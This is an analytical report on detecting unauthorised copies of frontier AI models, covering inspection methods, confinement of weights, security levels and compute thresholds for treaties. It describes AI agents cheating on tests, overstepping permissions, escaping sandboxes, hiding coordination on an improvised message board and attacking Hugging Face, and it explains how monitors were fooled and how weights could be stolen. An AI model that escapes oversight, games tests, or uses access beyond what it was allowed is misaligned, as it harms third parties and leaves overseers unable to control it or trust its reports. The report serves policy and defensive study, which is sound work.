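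At the highest rate SemiAnalysis measured for K3 on B300s, 128 chips would handle about 1.6 million tokens a second. At four bytes per token, a link of about 50 megabits a second could carry all of that text. To train a model the size of K3 jointly with other groups of chips, the 128 chips would have to send corrections for 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the corrections would total 5.6 terabytes and take about ten days to send over the same link. Training usually takes many thousands of steps, so a link this slow makes ordinary joint training impossible. Researchers are developing methods that exchange data less often or in smaller amounts, and inspectors would have to lower the limit on the link's speed as these methods improve. The 128 chips could still train a smaller model on their own.

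The narrow link does nothing against an unauthorised running copy, because it is meant to let inference through. It would only slow a thief, since K3's weights would take almost three days to pass through it.

### What each method could reveal

Either the owner or the tenant of a chip can obstruct most of these methods. An honest cloud company with a dishonest tenant can use its bills, meters and sensors, but it can't make the tenant tell the truth about what the chips are running.

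| Method | Needs the owner's cooperation? | Reveals private data? | Exists today? | Could identify a particular model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and billing records | Yes | Names and payments | Yes | No |
| Power meter for the whole site | No, if the electricity company helps | Very little | As a model on paper | No |
| Sensor on each chip's cable | Yes | Little, unless it is very precise | Tested on one chip | Nobody has shown it for a large model |
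| Readings from the chip's own software | Yes, and honest software | Little | Yes, in tests | No |
| Signed report from confidential computing | Yes, and the tenant's | No | Yes, but perhaps not secure against states | Yes, if it covers the weights |
| Declared workloads, partly re-run | Yes, and the tenant's | Yes, to the inspector | No | Yes, if the model is declared |
| Memory snapshots by a secure processor | Yes | Not if it works as planned | No | Yes, in principle |
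| Narrow outside links | Yes | Only the amount of traffic | Nearly | No |
| Reading the server's memory | Yes | Everything on the server | Yes, unless the tenant encrypts it | Yes |

Reading the memory is the only one of these methods that already works and can identify a model without the tenant's help. But it exposes everything else the tenant keeps on the server, so a cloud company would first want a good reason to suspect that server. Billing and power records would rarely provide one. A tenant could also block the inspection by turning on confidential computing, as a bank or hospital might.

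## Whether an unauthorised copy would be found

If anyone found a single unauthorised copy, it would probably be through signs of the theft, an unpaid bill, an attack traced to its source, or someone who revealed it.

| Copy | Who would most likely notice | From what | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One internal copy | The developer | Job logs, internal bills, monitoring of AI agents | Days to weeks, if the monitoring works |
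| A few excess copies at a licensed host | The developer's auditors or the host's staff | A count of the servers that hold the weights | At the next audit, or never |
| One private copy on outside machines | The developer, the police or an informant | The theft, fraud, attacks, tips | Possibly never |
| A thousand copies on outside machines | Cloud companies, intelligence services, insiders | Contracts, chip purchases, staff | Probably months |
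| A public service | The developer | The service's answers | Soon after launch, unless the operator disguises the model |

Only the estimate for an internal copy comes from a test. The other estimates are judgements based on how much each kind of copy costs and how many people it involves.

### Copies on the developer's own machines

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies also gave it confidential information about how they used these models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that in February and March, AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active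 investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

An agent that made an unauthorised copy of itself would probably do so because extra computing power would help it finish a task. When METR gave agents hard tasks, they routinely cheated or overstepped their permissions to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

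Agents in a rogue deployment could send requests to a copy of the model the company already runs, so the deployment doesn't have to include an unauthorised copy. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who discussed METR's report, describes the minimal rogue deployment as having enough computing power for about one copy of an existing leading model. To load their own copy, the agents would also need the model's weights, and at Anthropic and OpenAI two people have to approve access to those. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, but Wiblin could not tell whether it was in force by May.

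METR also tested Anthropic's defences. Its researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside the company, acting as a model trying to escape supervision. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR believes they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. Today's models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor can read the equivalent of those notes. METR therefore concludes that it would be very hard for current models to do what Rein did.

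Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model within a few days, or at most weeks. Any single action might escape notice, but the model would need many actions to achieve anything important. It would leave traces in cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, which investigators could compare with its transcripts and the commands it had run. Models were also poor at planning such actions. When METR showed Anthropic's best internal models a list of plans, half of them effective, the models did little better than chance at picking out the effective ones.

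A developer could not detect a single copy from its total use of computing power, because a copy the size of Kimi K3 would take up less than 0.002% of the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. To find one, the developer has to link every job on its machines to an employee and a project, so that a job without an owner stands out. An investigator searching the rest of the world cannot do this because they do not control the machines.

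Rein's estimate is for one company that had volunteered for the test. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", so its finding for early 2026 may already understate the risk.

### Excess copies at a licensed host

Suppose a cloud company is allowed to run 1,000 copies of a developer's model and secretly runs ten more for a customer the developer has not approved. The extra copies raise chip-hours and power use by 1%, which is less than the usual difference between a busy week and a quiet one.

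The developer mostly sees the payments the host passes on. If the host concealed the extra customer's payments, it would appear to use 1% more computing power per dollar it reported. Longer texts or less efficient batching could have the same effect.

An auditor with access to the host's machines could count the servers that hold the weights and compare the number with the contract. The developer could count them itself if it kept the weights encrypted and released the key separately to each server. Without either check, finding an unauthorised copy depends on the host's honesty, or on someone who knows about the arrangement coming forward, such as the engineer who loaded the weights or the salesperson who found the customer.

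A large host has strong reasons to be honest. If Amazon ran even a few extra copies, it would risk losing much of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised it. A small cloud company has less to lose, and a host of any size might give in to pressure from its own government.

### A single copy on outside machines

The best chance to detect a stolen copy is before it runs. A developer that monitors the data leaving its network may notice a transfer as large as a set of weights. It would then know which model was taken and when, and could alert the police and the cloud companies. Nobody would have a reason to start searching if the theft went unnoticed.

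A thief who works for the developer may be harder to notice than an outsider. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, claims to be 90% sure that Chinese spies have already infiltrated both companies and could steal models at any time. Nobody appears to have confirmed this. Coxon also says that AI companies vet new employees less strictly than defence contractors do, which could be true even if the claim about spies is false.

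Once the copy is running, somebody has to pay for the hardware. A criminal group or a government could easily afford that, but an AI that had escaped without human help would find it harder. Wiblin mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four attempts. At Hyperstack's price, $5,000 would rent 32 H100s for 78 hours, so the copy would have to start earning within about three days. Newer models may be better at this. The copy could also steal money or take over someone else's server, but then the victim would have a reason to investigate.

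If the copy's agents break into other computers, the owners may notice too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected an intrusion by AI agents in July 2026 within days, using a language model to separate real warning signs from everyday noise. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack within hours from more than 17,000 recorded events. But it did not know which model the attacker had used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safety rules bypassed or one whose weights anyone can download.

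Finding the server that holds the weights would be harder still. An agent usually depends on three separate machines, and investigators who start from a break-in first reach the machine that runs the agent's code. To reach the server with the weights, they may need help from two more owners, possibly in different countries.

A tip is more likely when more people know about the copy. A state laboratory that used a stolen model would need engineers to run it and researchers to work with it, and any of them might talk or defect. One person with a rented server doesn't have to tell anybody. The rewards in the proposed Stop Stealing our Chips Act are for reports about chip exports, so they would not go to an engineer who reported a stolen model on legally sold chips.

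### What open-source intelligence could find

Open-source intelligence is information that anyone can lawfully collect, such as internet address records, company filings, satellite images and social media posts. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders could use it to detect AI systems operating beyond human control. The paper lists 12 traces and rates how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal. The table gives seven of them. The last column is an inference about a copy that runs privately on its own accelerators, and is not part of the paper's ratings.

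| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Would it reveal a private copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI | High | High | Only if the copy talks to people who publish the conversations |
| Traffic to companies that run leading models | Medium | High | No, because the copy doesn't need them |
| Unexpected connections, or a system spreading to new machines | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High | Possibly, if cloud companies share their records |
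| Leaked keys and other traces in public code | High | Medium | Only if the copy's agents publish code |
| Databases of AI incidents | High | Medium | Only after somebody notices harm and reports it |
| Habits in how agents choose web addresses and cloud companies | Medium | Medium | Possibly, by linking several machines to one operator |
| Activity at an inhuman pace or around the clock | Medium | Low | Hardly, since ordinary software does the same |

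Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the companies that run leading models the most reliable sign currently available. One of their interviewees, a cybersecurity director, said leading models need at least 8 to 16 GPUs, or 72 or more if they are mixtures of experts. Few companies can run these models, so most agents have to send their requests to one of those companies.

That helps to find agents that depend on somebody else's copy, but an unauthorised copy serves its own agents, so there may be no such traffic to observe. The figure of 72 also fits an efficient public service better than a private copy, since K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are both mixtures of experts and run on eight accelerators. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that an agent running entirely on its operator's hardware leaves almost no trace that outsiders can see. They have in mind models whose weights are freely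 available, but the operator of a stolen model would be in the same position.

The study draws on existing literature and 14 interviews, gathered over twelve weeks. Its methods are untested on a real case because nobody had confirmed one. An interviewee who used to work in security detection said of years of attempts to flag unusual computer behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better, but nobody can yet write one for an escaped model from experience.

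The closest thing to field data is a set of more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems, which users shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, collected them and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as models deceiving their users or evading restrictions. This shows that outsiders can detect bad behaviour in systems with many users. But a private copy may have only one user, who has good reason not to share the conversations.

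### One copy among a million

Suppose someone invented a test that could detect unauthorised copies from outside the server, catching 99% of them and wrongly flagging 0.1% of ordinary workloads. Suppose also that the world is running a million workloads the size of one copy, about as many as its chips have room for, and that exactly one of them is unauthorised.

The test would very probably flag the copy, but it would also flag about 1,000 ordinary workloads. An investigator who chose one of the alarms at random would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing the right one. In general:

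share of alarms that are true = copies × catch rate ÷ (copies × catch rate + ordinary workloads × false-alarm rate)

| Workloads tested | Unauthorised copies among them | True alarms expected | False alarms expected | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 91% |
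| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |

The assumed test is far better than any existing test. Gargiulo and Kulp's program made errors about 3% of the time in the easier task of telling training from inference. A test that wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary workloads would cause 30,000 false alarms.

A team of nine could clear a thousand false alarms in a year if each alarm took one investigator two days. But the investigator would probably have to read the server's memory, which requires the tenant's consent or a court order. Few judges would grant an order on evidence that is wrong 999 times out of 1,000, and the servers would be in dozens of countries.

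Repeating the test might not help. If its errors were random, monthly testing would cause 12,000 false alarms a year, although a workload flagged month after month would deserve attention. If the errors had a lasting cause, such as an ordinary model that resembles the stolen one, the test would flag the same innocent tenants every time. Investigators could clear them once and then ignore them, but the test would probably keep missing the real copy if it missed it the first time.

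The test also has to be used on the chips running the copy. If only the five hyperscalers used it, and the copy was equally likely to be on any of the world's chips, the chance of finding the copy would fall from 99% to about 70%. A thief who knew about the test would avoid the hyperscalers' chips, so the real chance would be lower.

### Why a private copy looks ordinary

Thousands of organisations could have a legitimate copy of K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the weights are freely available. A group of chips running a very large model is therefore less suspicious than it would be if only developers and their licensed hosts had such models.

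Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers can no longer observe or trace how people use a model once its weights are public. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework lists ordinary reasons for running a model privately. Some organisations have to keep sensitive data on their own premises, some lack a reliable internet connection, and others want to adapt a model to a language that the big developers neglect. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, which limits the number of private copies but doesn't make them rare enough to be suspicious.

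From outside, a criminal group's copy of a large model might look much the same as a legitimate one. When Hugging Face was investigating an attack, it first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the attack records from leaving the company. To an outsider, this would have been a large model on private hardware, processing attack code and stolen credentials.

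Honest tenants could help by proving which model they run. The weights of K3 are public, so a signed report that a server has loaded exactly those weights would reveal no secrets. Investigators could then take the server off their list. A company that had trained K3 further on its own data would find this method harder to use, because its weights would no longer match the published file.

### Narrowing the search

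Investigators do better if they can exclude most workloads before they use the test. Suppose a developer knows the date on which someone stole its weights. If 3% of the million copy-sized workloads started in the following month, 30,000 remain. If one in 30 of those belongs to a customer whose identity nobody has properly checked, 1,000 remain, and the test should produce about one false alarm. (Both fractions are invented for the example.)

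The copy may no longer be on the list. If there were a 60% chance that the thief started within a month and used a poorly checked account, the chance of catching the copy would be about 59%. An investigator has to weigh that against a longer list that almost certainly includes the copy but also contains 1,000 false alarms.

The model's size could also narrow the search. A model five times the size of K3 would need four linked B300 servers, so investigators could ignore anyone with only one. They would still have to consider companies that link several servers to run smaller models more efficiently.

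A good tip narrows the search more than any of these. If an informant names a company, investigators may have only a hundred servers to check, and about nine out of ten alarms would be correct. Investigators could then simply ask a judge for permission to inspect all hundred servers.

### A thousand copies

If a thousand unauthorised copies were spread over the million workloads, the same test would raise about 990 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Investigators would typically need to examine only two alarms to find a copy, compared with about 500 on average if there were a single copy.

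Someone might find a copy even without a test. Suppose each copy had only a 1% chance per year of coming to light by accident, for example because a system administrator wondered why a server was so busy. If these accidents were independent, the chance that someone would find at least one of the thousand copies would be 57% within a month and almost 100% within a year. The first discovery would reveal the theft, and the server's payment records and connections might lead investigators to other copies, though not necessarily to all of them.

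An operator who kept all the copies in one place would risk fewer accidents but would need a large site. Perhaps 140 to 260 sites worldwide are big enough. Investigators could ask the owner of each what it is used for and compare the answers with chip deliveries and known customers. Renting the hardware would cost about $560 million a year, and the operator would need staff to run it. A Chinese company that rented this much capacity abroad would be 27 to 43 times over the limit in the American remote-access rule, so the data centre provider would have to ask questions about the company.

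None of this gives investigators access to a site that belongs to the government behind the theft. Satellite images could show that the site exists and roughly how much power it uses. Another country would probably need a spy, a defector or intercepted messages to learn that the site runs a stolen model. A programme with hundreds of users offers more chances for all three than a single server does.

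### A public service

A public service has to attract customers, and the developer can become one of them. If the developer has trained its model to react to a secret phrase, as Banerjee suggests, it can try the phrase on the day the service opens. Otherwise, it can compare the service's answers with its own model's answers to thousands of unusual questions.

The comparison can mislead because of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI, said six AI firms based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A distilled model may closely resemble the original without containing any of its weights. A developer that found a suspiciously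 similar service would therefore have reason to investigate, but not proof that anyone had stolen the weights.

The operator also has to collect money, answer complaints and rent or buy a lot of hardware, such as the roughly 240 racks that a million coding agents would need. Payment companies, suppliers and employees would know who the operator was, even if they believed it had developed the model itself.

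A smaller service for selected customers would be harder to find. Criminals could sell access to a stolen model in closed forums and serve a few dozen buyers with one server. But each new buyer could be a police officer or become an informant, so the operator could earn more from new buyers only by taking a greater risk of being found.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI itself started the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so they were not running on an unauthorised copy. It was running them on its own machines to test how well its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and looked for the answers to the test. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages on a board they had improvised inside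 OpenAI's systems, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. The first message appeared on 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. But the people who responded to a system failure in early July did not know how important these signs were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, and by then the agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

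Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk by OpenAI that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because someone had used them in the attack, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

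The incident supports both halves of METR's finding. Agents took unauthorised actions for more than two months, much longer than the few days or weeks that Rein expected at Anthropic. But OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and once it investigated in earnest, it connected the agents to the attack in about a day. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though this is the company's own assessment of an incident it had already studied.

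OpenAI ended the attack without having to search the world's data centres. It began stopping the test runs on 19 July and later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI reported the theft of passwords and data, but not of weights. If the same agents had been running on a stolen copy, Hugging Face would have observed much the same attack, but OpenAI couldn't have ended it by stopping its own runs.

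False alarms also do less harm when a company controls the machines. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A mistaken pause delays some of its research. A cloud company that paused its tenants' activity in the same way would interrupt the work of hospitals and banks, and with a thousand false alarms for every true one, it would soon stop acting on the alarms.

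## Rules that would keep the largest models at known sites

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it controlled the machines they ran on. Some researchers want rules that would give inspectors similar control over every copy of a dangerous model by keeping its weights at a few guarded sites. Searching other data centres would then be necessary only if someone stole the weights from those sites.

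### Confining the weights

Scher and Thiergart favour confinement because inspectors can't check whether a country is using a model to design weapons, for example, unless they know of every running copy. Every copy must also run under the agreed oversight, such as a filter that checks requests and answers. A single missed copy defeats the scheme, because its owner can use it for whatever the filter blocks elsewhere. A search is unlikely to find every copy, because even a very good test would raise about a thousand false alarms for one real copy. But if the weights can't leave a building, inspectors only have to count the copies inside it.

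Scher and Thiergart also consider looser arrangements. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can unlock them, but anyone who broke one such chip's protection would have the weights. A more speculative idea is to run a small part of the model, perhaps one layer, at a monitored centre and the rest on unmonitored machines. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so the unmonitored machines would do almost all the work, but for each token they would have to send data to the centre and wait for the result. A round trip to a centre 1,000 km away takes 10 milliseconds over optical fibre, which would limit a single text to about 100 tokens a second if each pass produces one token. The scheme would fail if somebody trained a substitute for the missing layer.

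They expect confinement to take one to five years to develop and warn that it may be the only chance to monitor inference, since nobody can recall the weights once they have spread.

Either Colossus 2 or Stargate Abilene could run a service as large as OpenAI's in late 2025, so capacity would not be a problem. The commercial cost would be higher for a developer that relies on licensed hosts, as Anthropic does for almost half of its revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would each have to guard their copies of Claude to the same standard as Anthropic or stop hosting them.

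### The security it would take

The usual scale for this kind of security comes from RAND, which interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, and breaking in with weapons. RAND sorts attackers into five categories by their resources, and each security level is the protection needed to withstand the matching category.

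*Security*, a talk on guarding data centres and weights, describes level 1 as enough to stop amateurs, level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 as protection for an organisation that is a priority target of a state. Attackers at level 5 may have the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Confining a model that states want to steal would take level 5 security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for purpose-built sites. The design divides the computer system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. It also calls for a mathematical proof that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended.

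The size of the weights makes a theft easier to notice, but K3's weights take only about 20 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection, so the outgoing link has to be much slower. One busy server needs about three megabits a second to send its text, and at that speed the weights would take 48 days to leave. A site with a thousand such servers needs a thousand times that capacity, and a thief who could use all of it would have the weights out in about 70 minutes. A large site therefore also has to check what is leaving.

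Most employees don't need to be able to copy the weights. RAND suggests interfaces that let them use the model without reading the whole file. The experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a major risk.

By December 2026, no leading developer appears to have said publicly that it had reached level 5. Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights, which makes theft by one employee harder, but a state could recruit two people. According to the *Security* talk, some developers' staff still kept weights on their own research hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

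Other proposals also treat level 5 as a future goal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group that wants American developers to be able to reach it "in the coming years", and to activate it within three to six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme for the same purpose.

Level 5 security would still not be enough for an international agreement. It protects a developer from foreign spies, but foreign inspectors also have to know that the developer or its government has not secretly taken a copy out. Scher and Thiergart therefore want security that other countries can verify and that holds even against the people who run the site. This is harder than guarding a company's property, because the company that employs the guards might itself take a copy.

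### Three thresholds

Confinement covers only models that nobody has stolen or published yet. Inspectors could also monitor the hardware, but they would need a rule for which sites to include. Scher and Thiergart ask whether monitoring data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be enough, or whether the threshold should be 10,000 or 1,000. They conclude that nobody can say yet, because the answer depends on which activities are dangerous and how quickly the technology improves.

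A later draft treaty from MIRI sets a much lower limit. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), any group of AI chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than people.

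The table shows what three of these limits would cover if someone ran a model on separate hardware. A copy hidden inside a larger data centre would be at a monitored site anyway.

| Limit for one site, in H100-equivalents | One copy of K3 | A thousand copies of K3 | A public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | No | No | Only a very large one such as OpenAI's, and not if it is spread over nine or more sites |
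| 1,000 | No | Yes at one site, no in a thousand server rooms | Yes, unless it is split into small sites |
| 16 | Yes, in most set-ups | Yes, in most set-ups | Yes |

A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would leave inspectors with few companies to deal with. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that only around a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing power for frontier models. But that limit would miss a state running a thousand stolen copies, which need 20,000 to 32,000 H100-equivalents. A limit of 1,000 would catch them if they were all at one site, but only the lowest limit would cover a single copy.

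Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 H100s with training in mind. At half their top 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10²² calculations, the point at which the draft requires inspectors to approve a training run. They would take two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the draft bans training. The draft lets people keep using existing models, so inspectors would mainly check whether chips are being used for training. A server running a stolen model could pass such a check unless the rules also limited which models it may run.

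The limit covers any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more accelerator memory than they have (1,280 GB). (The draft measures computing speed at 16 bits rather than 8, but this makes little difference for the chips in the table.) K3's weights fill 1,561 GB, so any group of accelerators that holds all of them exceeds the memory limit. An appendix to the draft restates the rule without the memory limit, which would exempt several of these machines.

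| Hardware | What it can run | H100-equivalents | Accelerator memory | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | K3 | 20 | 2,304 GB | Yes |
| 32 H100s | K3 | 32 | 2,560 GB | Yes |
| 16 H200s | K3 | 16 | 2,256 GB | Only because of memory |
| 100 H20s | Four copies of K3 | 15 | 9,600 GB | Only because of memory |
| 8 H200s | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or K3 cut to 2.5 bits | 8 | 1,128 GB | No |
| Server with 1,536 GB of ordinary memory | K3, very slowly | Almost none | None | No |

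The server with eight H200s is the most important gap, because it is a standard product that can run one of the largest public models at a useful speed. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. On its own, a rule covering groups with more than 8 would still miss this server, which has exactly 8, but a matching memory limit of 640 GB would include it.

An operator could also try to split one copy among four servers in separate buildings, each with eight H100s. This would be illegal because the draft counts chips that work together as one group, even if the connection between them is slow. But inspectors would have to discover that the servers were connected, and each would look small enough to ignore.

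Lower limits are much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find groups of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of an agreement, those above 1,000 within ten days, those above 100 within a hundred days, and the rest within two years. Satellites and electricity records help find the largest sites, but hardly any groups below 1,000. To find small groups, authorities would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, informants and police posing as chip buyers or sellers.

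The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. If 1,000 to 20,000 sites could run one copy of K3, a limit of 16 could mean monitoring many times more sites than the agency does. The draft deals with this by moving small groups of chips into larger facilities, so that inspectors have a manageable number to monitor.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose governments agreed on a limit today and never changed it. Five trends would affect how well it worked.

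Chips are getting more memory. An H100 has 80 GB and a B300 has 288 GB, so the smallest number of chips that can hold K3's weights has fallen from 20 to six. Six B300s would have little memory left for text, and splitting the model six ways would be awkward. But they have the computing capacity of only 15 H100s, so a limit of 16 H100-equivalents based on computing capacity alone would already fail to cover them. A limit on total memory, in gigabytes, avoids this problem because K3 takes up the same space on any chip.

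The number of chips is also growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If both trends continue, a site with a given computing capacity will need half as much power after about two years. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 85 megawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2 and only a little over 40 two years later, so its cooling equipment would be harder to spot. More sites would also pass any fixed limit. If the world's stock of chips tripled every year and the average site stayed the same size, inspectors would have nine times as many sites to visit after two years.

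Better algorithms reduce the hardware needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the calculation required falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. To keep up, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have brought roughly two years' worth of improvement by itself. MIRI's draft therefore also bans much research on AI algorithms.

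These estimates cover training, but better methods can also make a finished model smaller. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash matched the base version of the much larger V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash would fit on two B200s, which count as about five H100-equivalents, far below the lowest of the three limits.

Keeping a model's weights at known sites doesn't stop others from learning the methods that produced it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this knowledge is spread over code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. A competitor who learns a better method can build a small, capable model without stealing any weights.

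The largest models are growing, which helps inspectors. A model five times the size of K3 would need about 80 H100-equivalents, well above the lowest limit. But parameters can increase faster than memory needs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as R1, but its file is only about a third larger because it stores most of them in 4 bits instead of 8. In roughly the time between the two models, the memory of Nvidia's leading chips rose by half, from 192 to 288 GB, so V4-Pro needs no more of the latest chips than R1 needed of the leading chips at its release.

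Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models by an amount that depends on the test used. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This is a rough guide to the open-weight lag, because many of the strongest open models, including K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, come from Chinese companies. If the lag is six months, guarding a closed model keeps its abilities scarce for about that long, unless companies stop publishing weights.

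### The best model of the day and a model of fixed ability

Whether a limit still works after a few years depends on what it is meant to control. A government worried about a rival's progress in AI research cares about the best model of the day, while one worried that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon cares about a fixed level of ability. That ability remains just as dangerous when much better models exist.

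| Trend | Places that can run the best model of the day | Places that can run a model of fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| More memory per chip | More | More |
| More chips | More | More |
| Better algorithms | Unclear, because developers can use the savings to build stronger models | More |
| Larger leading models | Fewer | No change |
| Open-weight models catch up | No change | More, because anyone can get the weights |

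The number of copies that fit on the world's chips can grow much faster for a model of fixed capability than for the best model available. Suppose, using invented growth rates, that each year the world's accelerator memory triples, the best model's file doubles in size, and the file of a model as capable as K3 shrinks to a third of its size. The world's chips have room for about 1 to 1.6 million copies of K3 today. After two years, they would have room for 2.3 to 3.6 million copies of the best model then available, but 81 to 130 million copies of a model as good as K3 is now.

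The smallest suitable machine would change even more. After two years, a model with K3's abilities would take up about 173 GB, which one B200 could just hold. After four years, it would take up about 19 GB and fit on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB. Nobody knows whether models can shrink that far without losing abilities. If they can, a limit on large groups of chips would no longer restrict models with those abilities, and inspectors would have to monitor home computers instead. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

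The best model at any given time could stay confined for longer. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect", in which more computing power produces better models, so whoever has the most chips may stay ahead even as everyone's methods improve. If the best model's file grew fourfold each year while the world's accelerator memory tripled, the number of copies the world could run would fall. They suggest that monitoring the 50 largest data centres might be enough if the trends turn out favourably, but they think inspectors will probably have to monitor far more.

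### Objections to concentrating models on purpose

Keeping the strongest models at a few sites would give a lot of power to whoever controls those sites. Scher and colleagues reply that a private company might otherwise build a superhuman AI, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Their draft would prevent anyone from building one and let companies keep their chips, under supervision. But this is an argument for halting development, not for confinement alone. If rules only confined the weights while companies kept building stronger models, the site owners would gain power with each new model. The draft would also concentrate political power, since its governing council would start with only the United States and China, each able to veto decisions.

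A second worry is that a few valuable sites would attract attackers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes an "unprecedented concentration of value" in data centres that train leading models, and expects both states and insiders to target them. For theft, though, having fewer sites can still be safer, because every site holds the same weights and a thief has to succeed only once:

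chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − chance per site)^number of sites

In an invented example, 20 sites each have a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 33%. With three sites it is 14%, even if each is a more attractive target and its own risk rises to 5%. Having fewer sites also makes it affordable to build each one to a high standard.

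However, a service that runs at only three sites is easier to sabotage, because an attacker has to disable every site to stop it. MIRI's draft describes this as an advantage, because other countries could disable the chips of a government that broke the agreement. A government that depends on those chips for its hospitals or army may see this vulnerability as a reason not to sign.

Small owners who run a model locally to protect their data would lose some privacy. Under MIRI's draft, a hospital with one B300 server might have to move it to a monitored facility and use it over the internet. Not every check would require inspectors to read the hospital's data, but the hospital would have to trust the facility and its staff.

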